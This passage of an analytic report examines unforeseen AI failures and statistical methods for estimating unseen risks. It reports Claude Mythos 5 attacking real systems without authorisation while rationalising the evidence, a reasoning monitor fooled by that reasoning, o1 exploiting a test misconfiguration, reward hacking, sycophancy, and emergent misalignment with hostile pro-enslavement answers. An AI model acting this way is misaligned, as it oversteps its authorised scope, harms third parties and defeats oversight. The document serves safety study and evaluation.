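To test the explanation, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 at various points in the record and changed the evidence in front of it. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. An older model, Claude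 Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, that model went ahead much less often.

The company had foreseen that models might attack real systems, so it used environments it believed were isolated. It had wrongly concluded that these exercises could not reach the internet. The models' recklessness was more familiar. Anthropic had already described one model searching for other users' credentials and another making excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also describes a close precedent, in a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a misconfiguration in the surrounding test system and used it to get the answer.

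Still, Anthropic admits that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

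The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic considers its four incidents more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic is judging its own product here, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate.

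### Pictures that became ostriches

In the early 2010s, neural networks became much better at recognising objects in photographs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that small changes to a picture could change how these networks classified it. Their designers had expected such changes to make no difference, since the object in the picture stays the same.

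They started with a picture x that a network f classified correctly and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the smallest change r that would produce the wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

while keeping every pixel within the permitted range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search. It succeeded for every picture they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The alterations averaged about 0.65% of the range of pixel values, and a person could hardly see them.

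Szegedy and colleagues called these pictures adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, they compared their calculated changes with random noise. When noise made the digits barely readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, but calculated changes about one-sixteenth as strong as the noise reduced its accuracy to zero. Other networks also misclassified some of the altered digits. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered for a larger one, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise. Even networks trained on entirely different examples shared some weaknesses.

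A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Researchers had first suspected that networks were too irregular or had memorised their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the main cause was that networks behave too much like plain weighted sums. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If someone changes every pixel by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the total, the total goes up by

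150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5.

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by only about √150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02, so a designer who tested a network with random noise would have found nothing wrong. A shift of 7.5 would overturn the six-point lead that cat had over dog in the earlier softmax example.

Specialists in computer security were less surprised than specialists in vision, because they had been studying how spammers get past learned filters since at least 2004. Earlier in 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues had shown in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* that an attacker could calculate changes to a handwritten digit that would fool a classifier. But few people had expected such tiny changes to be enough, or the same changes to work on several networks. Szegedy and colleagues describe the belief in robustness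 as an assumption left implicit in arguments about why deep networks work, and most designers had probably never examined it.

### Insecure code and a hostile model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to specialise it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. The examples contained no other bad behaviour.

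The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice in response to harmless requests, and admiration for Nazis. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and his colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

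In a control experiment, the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it did not become hostile elsewhere. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depended on whether the assistant appeared to be harming the user.

The team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they acquire in training. When they asked a model trained on insecure code how well aligned it was, it gave itself a low rating. Before publishing, they measured how surprising the results were by giving other researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asking how expected each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility towards humans.

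This is better evidence than anyone has for the other five cases, because the respondents did not know which outcomes were real, so hindsight could not influence them. The survey probably understates the surprise, because considering an outcome on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted. But it can't show that nobody had thought of the effect.

The nearest earlier finding was that fine-tuning can undo safety training. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that as few as ten harmful examples could make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The model Betley's team studied, by contrast, still refused many harmful requests but gave hostile answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

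One early explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many sorts of character, and fine-tuning shifts it towards whichever sort would produce the new examples. Suppose a helpful assistant would slip a security hole into a program one time in 100 and a malicious one half the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of "malicious" against "helpful" by 50. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay the same, which fits the control experiment well.

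Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct support in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

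Even so, the explanation would have been little help in predicting the result, because a careless programmer also writes insecure code without mentioning it. Someone who held this theory in 2024 might have predicted a sloppy model just as readily as a malicious one. The conditions for the effect are also uncertain. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found similar broad misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat in realistic programming tasks. When Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models, the models cheated consistently but became broadly misaligned only some of the time.

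### How far had anyone foreseen these failures?

The table sorts the six cases by what the people responsible had anticipated. "Expected in kind" means they had anticipated the general type of failure but not how it would happen.

| Failure | Whose expectations | How far foreseen | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Uber | Expected in kind, and partly in detail | How repeated reclassification would spoil the predicted path |
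| Flattery by GPT-4o | OpenAI | Expected in kind | That several useful changes would produce it together |
| Hidden reward hacking | Google | Expected in kind, and the effect itself closely predicted | That the penalty was reaching the reasoning |
| Claude's break-ins | Anthropic | Recklessness expected in kind, access to real systems ruled out | The open connection, and how far the models would go |
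| Adversarial examples | Designers of image classifiers | Ruled out, mostly without discussion | How tiny changes add up across many pixels |
| Emergent misalignment | Language model researchers | Unimagined, as far as anyone has shown | The link between insecure code and hostility |

The entries would often differ for another observer. A security specialist in 2013 might have considered adversarial examples an expected type of failure, and few of ChatGPT's users had heard of reward signals. Some entries also depend on the companies' accounts. A developer may prefer to call a failure a known type, which suggests that it understands the problem, or an unforeseeable one, which makes it look less negligent. OpenAI's account is fairly credible on this point because the company admits to prior discussion and ignored warnings, both unflattering.

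In the four cases that involved a company's own product or test, somebody had already described the general type of failure. But knowing the general type sometimes gives little help in foreseeing the specific failure. OpenAI could easily have tested for sycophancy before its release, because the problem had a name and researchers had published ways to measure it. Anthropic knew that its models were sometimes reckless, but to test for these incidents it would have had to think of an exercise with an accidental internet connection, contradictory clues and no permitted solution. A developer who says that a failure was of a known type should explain which test would have caught it and whether anyone could have thought of that test.

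None of the six failures was a black swan, because a black swan needs an extreme impact as well as surprise. Researchers discovered the two most surprising, adversarial examples and emergent misalignment, and neither did much direct harm. Adversarial examples are the closest to a black swan. They overturned a common assumption, and Goodfellow soon showed with arithmetic that they were almost inevitable, but so far their main effect has been to start a large field of research.

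The Tempe crash killed someone and was a disaster for Uber's self-driving programme, but the company had anticipated jaywalkers and trained its operators to watch for them. GPT-4o's flattery reached by far the most people. It lasted only a few days, partly because it was so obvious. An update that made the model only slightly more flattering might have stayed in use for months and done more harm in total.

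### Failures missing from the record

These six cases are not a fair sample of AI failures, because they include only failures that people noticed. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers discovered most known cases of reward hacking after the fact, in leading companies' systems, where outsiders can hardly run controlled experiments. A death on a public road brings in federal investigators, and millions of users will notice a chatbot that praises everything they write, but a model that gives slightly worse advice to one group of people may go unnoticed.

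The selection also distorts any estimate of how often developers are caught completely unprepared. Suppose a company's systems can fail in 100 ways, and its staff have imagined half of them. They test for those 50 and find 40, but come across only 5 of the other 50. Only 5 of the 45 kinds of failure in their records, or one in nine, were unimagined, although the true share is half. Foresight can also bias the record in the opposite direction, because a failure that developers foresee and prevent never becomes an incident.

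Anthropic's search for further break-ins shows how easily a case can be missed. It first examined about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a batch of records, and staff found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected by an automated first pass and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

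That is reassuring about break-ins, but the first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed a serious failure that didn't involve the internet. Reviewing the records with a model can also miss failures. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

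Sometimes a failure or ability goes unrecorded because nobody has invented a way to measure it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which matters to anyone who relies on that text to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it did not yet exist.

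## Can the chance of a failure never seen before be estimated?

A record without failures still limits how likely a failure can be. Suppose that a surgeon has performed a new operation on n patients and none of them has died. If each patient has the same probability p of dying, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. That chance shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the death rate p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one surgeon in twenty would complete n operations without a death. After 100 operations without a death, the upper limit is about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons with more than 30 patients, because many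 of them were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

The 3% is an upper limit, not a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that people who use such limits in later decisions to be cautious may get bad results. For example, a new operation with no deaths in 50 patients has an upper limit of 6%. If the old operation had a 4% death rate, a hospital comparing the two figures would reject the new one, even though the old one would usually have at least one death in 50 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell drug companies to use the rule for side effects that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale, which can make an effect that no trial participant suffered look more common than it is.

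The rule also depends on how carefully somebody looked for the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the trial checked for it. If nobody tested the patients' hearing, the absence of recorded hearing loss is very weak evidence that their hearing was unharmed.

The rule covers only one event, which must be chosen in advance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) discusses a New Zealand study of 75 types of cancer. The study recorded 58 new cases in 2006 among Māori women and girls under 30, and 38 of the types did not occur. For any single missing type, the rule of three limits its share of new cases to about 5%. But with so many missing types, the limit is much more likely to be too low for at least one of them. The usual correction allows for all 75 types and raises the limit to 12.6%.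 That limit rises with every type added to the list, and calculating it requires knowing how many types exist. Painsky derived a limit that applies to all the missing types at once and doesn't require that number. It is about 9% for 58 cases.

### Counting the kinds that appeared once

Painsky's limit applies to each missing type separately. A doctor might instead want to know how likely the next case is to be of any missing type. That probability, the total for all kinds of event not yet observed, is called the missing mass. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

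Suppose a company has sorted n reports of a chatbot's failures into kinds. It then receives one more report and shuffles the whole pile. Any report is equally likely to be the one that came last. The last report described a new kind of failure only if no other report in the pile describes the same kind. The chance that it was new is therefore the expected number of singletons, meaning kinds that appear exactly once, in a pile of n + 1 reports, divided by n + 1.

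The algebra gives the same result. If kind x has probability p_x, it is missing from n reports with probability (1 − p_x)^n, so

expected missing mass = Σ p_x (1 − p_x)^n,

expected singletons in n + 1 reports = (n + 1) × Σ p_x (1 − p_x)^n.

Dividing the second expression by n + 1 gives the first. The company has only n reports, so it uses the singletons among those:

missing mass ≈ number of singletons / n.

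If 40 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 reports, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next report describes a new kind of failure, is 40/1,000, or 4%. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds remain undiscovered, so the 4% could be spread over a hundred kinds or a million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same method to a language model's training data, using the items that appear only once to estimate how much the data leave out.

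Using n reports instead of n + 1 makes the estimate slightly too high on average. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a formula for the excess, which is 0.04 percentage points with 1,000 equally likely kinds and 1,000 reports. Chance can cause a much larger error. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error can reach about 0.61/n, which for 1,000 reports means a typical error of up to about 2.5 percentage points. Lee and Böhme also wrote a program that searches for better formulas. The ones it found had about 80% of Good-Turing's squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

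An error of 2.5 percentage points is tolerable if the missing mass is 30%, but not if someone needs to know whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee an error that is small relative to the missing mass. For instance, if every kind in the pile has appeared at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, although very rare kinds may remain unseen. A tester choosing which of several sources to search could then abandon a good one after an unlucky start. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) therefore recommends choosing the source with the highest upper limit on its missing mass, rather than the highest estimate.

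The 4% also counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. A company with 40 singletons would get the same figure whether they were spelling mistakes or medical errors.

### A rule for expecting novelty

Someone with too few reports for Good-Turing can start from her own expectations about novelty. In the 1990s Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell studied a rule for doing this, which Schipper connects with rational choice. Suppose she thinks that the order of past events doesn't matter. She also thinks that the chance of something new depends only on how many observations she has made and how many of them were new, and that the chance of a familiar kind depends only on its own count and the number of observations. After T observations, k of which were new when they occurred, her probability that the next one will be new is

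(αk + θ) / (T + θ),

where α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means that she expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means that each novelty makes her expect more of them.

Schipper explains the rule with an urn, from which each ball is drawn with a chance proportional to its weight. The urn starts with one black ball, which stands for novelty and has weight θ. A coloured ball, when drawn, goes back with a new ball of the same colour and weight 1. A black ball, when drawn, goes back with two new balls, a black one of weight α and one of a new colour with weight 1 − α. Each draw adds a total weight of 1, so after T draws, k of them black, the urn weighs T + θ, of which αk + θ is black.

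With α = 0.5, θ = 1 and 20 novelties in 100 observations, the chance that the next observation is new is (10 + 1)/101, or about 11%. Augustus De Morgan's rule of 1838, probably the oldest of its kind, is the special case with α = 0 and θ = 1. It gives 1/(T + 1), or about 1% after 100 observations, however many of them were new. This makes it a poor choice when new faults are common, as when an engineer's last 100 reports described 90 different faults.

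The answer depends heavily on α. With 20 novelties in 100 observations and θ = 1, an α of 0.2 gives a 5% chance that the next observation is a new kind, and an α of 0.8 gives 17%. The data can help in choosing α, because in a long series that follows the rule, the number of kinds seen only once is close to αk. The rule then gives nearly the same estimate as Good-Turing. The rule is most useful early on, but there are few data then to correct a bad choice of α.

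Both methods assume that the source of the observations stays the same. AI developers break this assumption whenever they release a new version of a model. The assumption that the order of the observations doesn't matter also fails if old faults disappear and new ones appear.

### Testing software like a rainforest

Ecologists use Good-Turing to estimate what fraction of the insects in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the idea to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to its species. An input that crashes the program counts as a different species from one that takes the same path without crashing. If the fuzzer has found no crashes, any crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input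 belongs to a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on a program that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and there were 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours there were 95 such paths among 124.8 million inputs, so the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. By the end of the week, AFL had found no crashes.

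Estimating how many paths are left is harder. Böhme used a formula from ecology, roughly the square of the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 107 missing paths, but AFL found about 300 more in the next six days. Such errors may arise partly because AFL concentrates on variations of inputs that have led somewhere new, instead of sampling at random. Between the tenth and fifteenth minutes of the same test, the share of the program's statements that had run rose from 71% to 83%, compared with a forecast of 72%.

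Some engineers doubt that anyone can extrapolate from software tests. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) quotes John Rushby's argument that an engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, whereas a program may behave completely differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme answers that Good-Turing estimates how often the fuzzer will find something new, wherever it lies among the possible inputs, and doesn't assume smoothness.

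This estimate works well for random inputs but poorly for attackers. A security hole that one random input in a trillion would expose adds almost nothing to the missing mass, but an attacker who knows about it can use it every time. Böhme accepts that the guarantee covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and failures that the testing tool can recognise. A tool that detects memory errors may miss an input that gives an intruder an administrator's powers. Even so, the estimate improves on common practice. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices, where staff relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop testing.

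Fuzzing measures how often machine-generated inputs trigger new behaviour, which may differ greatly from how often users trigger it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply Good-Turing to the defects that users encounter in a trial version. They call the share of singletons an upper bound on the chance that the next user encounters an undiscovered defect, but it is a bound only on average. In one simulation, they gave a program 20 equally common defects and repeatedly compared the estimate with the true chance.

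| Defects encountered, including repeats | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | How often the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the bound held only slightly more than half the time. In the last row it held 89% of the time, but that is also how often all 20 defects had already turned up, leaving nothing to find. If one was still missing, the true chance of meeting it was 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only with five singletons, and on average there was fewer than one. The bound therefore failed in almost every case where a defect remained. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest that developers add a margin for sampling error, which is necessary for a real upper limit.

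They also argue that the estimate covers defects hidden behind other defects. If a fault on one screen stops users from reaching the next, the hidden faults can affect at most the users who meet the first one. This argument holds if the first fault is undiscovered. But if 10% of users have already reported it, it isn't a singleton and adds nothing to the estimate. Once the developers repair it, those users will reach a part of the program that nobody has tested, and the developers will need a new estimate.

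The method also requires a count of how often each defect was encountered, which automatic crash reports can provide. Public lists of defects usually contain one entry for each defect, however many people encountered it. Nearly every defect therefore appears only once, and the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind would be close to 100%. Good-Turing would have the same problem with a public database of AI incidents that gave each kind of failure one entry.

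### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A developer may test a language model on a thousand prompts before users send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour at the larger scale. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. Measuring it lets a tester distinguish a prompt that works one time in 100 from one that works one time in a million, even if the model refused both the first time.

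A few prompts with very high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the danger. To forecast the highest probabilities, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern from extreme value theory, so the score that one prompt in n exceeds rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

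On such a line, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor. The table shows how quickly the danger can grow if that factor is two. (The figures are invented.)

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that about one prompt exceeds | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

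A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But among 100,000 similar prompts, she should expect to find one that produces a harmful answer about 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before safety training. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of generating complete answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

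Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, 75% of forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

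Taleb's objection to extreme value theory, that nobody has enough extremes to estimate the tail, is weaker here than in finance, because developers can generate additional extreme prompts while economists have only the crashes that have occurred. But in their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the same generator for the forecast and test prompts. They did not study what happens when users send different kinds of prompt, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

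Measuring an elicitation probability well from complete answers takes tens of thousands of answers if the behaviour occurs once in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs less computation. To show why such measurements matter, they first sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

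Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these figures, because one wrongly flagged answer is enough for a request to be counted. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer is harmless. This judge must have made fewer such errors on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since the figure was only 17.9%, but even a lower error rate could have inflated it.

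To estimate the chance from fewer answers, they use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, collect answers from this altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered model gives it half the time. Each such answer gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the altered model gives that answer 250 times in 500, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Ordinary sampling would most likely have produced no harmful answers in 500 attempts. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match estimates from ordinary sampling.

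Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading hatred of foreigners, the most effective rewording raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who measured only the original wording would have missed this higher risk.

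The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they had divided the requests at random, so nearly every request in the larger group closely resembled one in the smaller group. Real users will also ask about subjects that no tester included. The study didn't cover long conversations or models that reason before answering, and the method requires access to a model's parameters, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models.

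Both forecasting methods require somebody to name a behaviour first, since a judge can't look for a failure without a description of it. OpenAI could have used these methods to measure how often GPT-4o flattered its users, but only after deciding to test for flattery. Before 2025, nobody had a reason to tell a judge to look for hostility in a model trained on insecure code. Good-Turing lets testers name a failure after it appears, but they still have to recognise it as one.

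The test prompts must also resemble the prompts the model receives in use. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during long exercises with contradictory clues about whether the targets were real. The company would have learned little about that situation from a forecast based on a thousand ordinary hacking exercises, even if the curve fitted the data well.

### When the calculation may be wrong

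A very low estimate has a further weakness, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on the risk of a catastrophe gives its probability only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

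Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000. Her probability should then be

10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6.

The adjusted probability is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been 10%, the same doubts would have made almost no difference. So the adjustment matters mainly for the tiny probabilities people quote to show that a catastrophe is not worth worrying about.

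The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1% to 2% of the time when they administer drugs, even though the calculations are simple and a patient's life may depend on them.

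Some of the worst flaws are unknown unknowns. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

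Ord and colleagues also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself, and one influential paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The paper's argument took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did turn out to have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't. Two researchers pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year.

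That case shows the importance of P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the maximum risk from a larger collider at CERN must mostly reflect the chance that the collider's safety assessment is flawed, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100. This is correct as an upper limit but would be far too high as an estimate, because a bad argument for safety doesn't make a disaster certain. The limit still has to be multiplied by P(X | not A), and hardly anyone knows what value to give that probability. Like the conservationist's catch-all, it covers everything the analysts failed to consider.

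Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in the report could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can't be lower by more than one in a billion. They accept that their own argument may be wrong. But even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the chance that all the arguments are flawed. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The CERN physicists took a similar approach to the fear that their collider might create a black hole. They argued that any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, other physics made a dangerous kind unlikely. If that was also wrong,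 black holes from natural collisions should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought this combination was much stronger than any single argument, but not enough to settle the matter.

Two arguments that share an assumption can both fail if that assumption is false. Angell and colleagues checked importance sampling against ordinary sampling, which is a good test of the importance weights. But the same judge decided which answers were harmful for both estimates, so they would agree even if the judge missed the same kind of harm in each.

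## How can developers search for problems nobody has named?

Most safety tests, like forecasts of rare behaviour, can only cover failures that somebody has already named. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one tests for and whether they understand that risk.

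| Category | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks that people already monitor | Offensive language | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but do not fully understand | New ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Risks that researchers understand but safety testers overlook | Distribution shift | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Harmful behaviour that emerges among several models | 2 |

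About four in five benchmarks test for documented problems, and only one in a hundred looks for something unforeseen. Two team members first classified ten benchmarks and compared their answers, and then the whole team divided up the work. A second team member checked each decision. Yu and colleagues still say the counts indicate trends rather than precise amounts.

The last category is hard to make sense of, because whoever writes a benchmark has to decide which answers count as failures, and she can't do that for a failure she hasn't thought of. Yu and colleagues seem to use the category for studies that found something unexpected. One of the two is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write test questions and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to the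 user and to express a desire to acquire resources. But the study looks more like a search for known unknowns, because the researchers had chosen which behaviours the questions should cover, and theorists had been predicting an interest in resources for over a decade.

The "unknown knowns" are doubtful too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed distribution shift as a safety problem in 2016, so safety researchers almost certainly knew about it.

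A failure also changes category once a search has found it, so the next benchmark for it tests a known known. Even a field that was very good at discovering problems would therefore have mostly benchmarks for known knowns. Yu and colleagues also looked only for papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, so they would have missed many open-ended investigations. Their count shows that benchmarks are seldom exploratory, but it is weak evidence of how often researchers search for new failures.

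The figures on test format are easier to interpret. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 used a fixed set of data and 143 tested a single exchange with the model. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during runs of at least ten hours, and a benchmark of single exchanges could not have revealed that.

### Exploring without a checklist

Developers can explore a model without a list of failures to check for. They try something, read the answer and follow up on whatever looks odd. Betley's team found emergent misalignment in roughly this way, then ran more experiments until they could describe it.

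The first report of a new problem will often be vague, like OpenAI testers' complaints about GPT-4o, because a problem without a name is hard to describe. The report will look weak beside a benchmark score, even if the benchmark measures something else.

People are also too slow to explore a large model by themselves. Yu and colleagues recommend several ways to automate the work, such as programs that repeatedly alter a prompt, tests written by language models, and experiments in which several models interact. Programs that alter prompts are good at finding new routes to a failure, but a judge still has to recognise the failure, and a judge that looks only for dangerous instructions will miss flattery however many prompts are tried.

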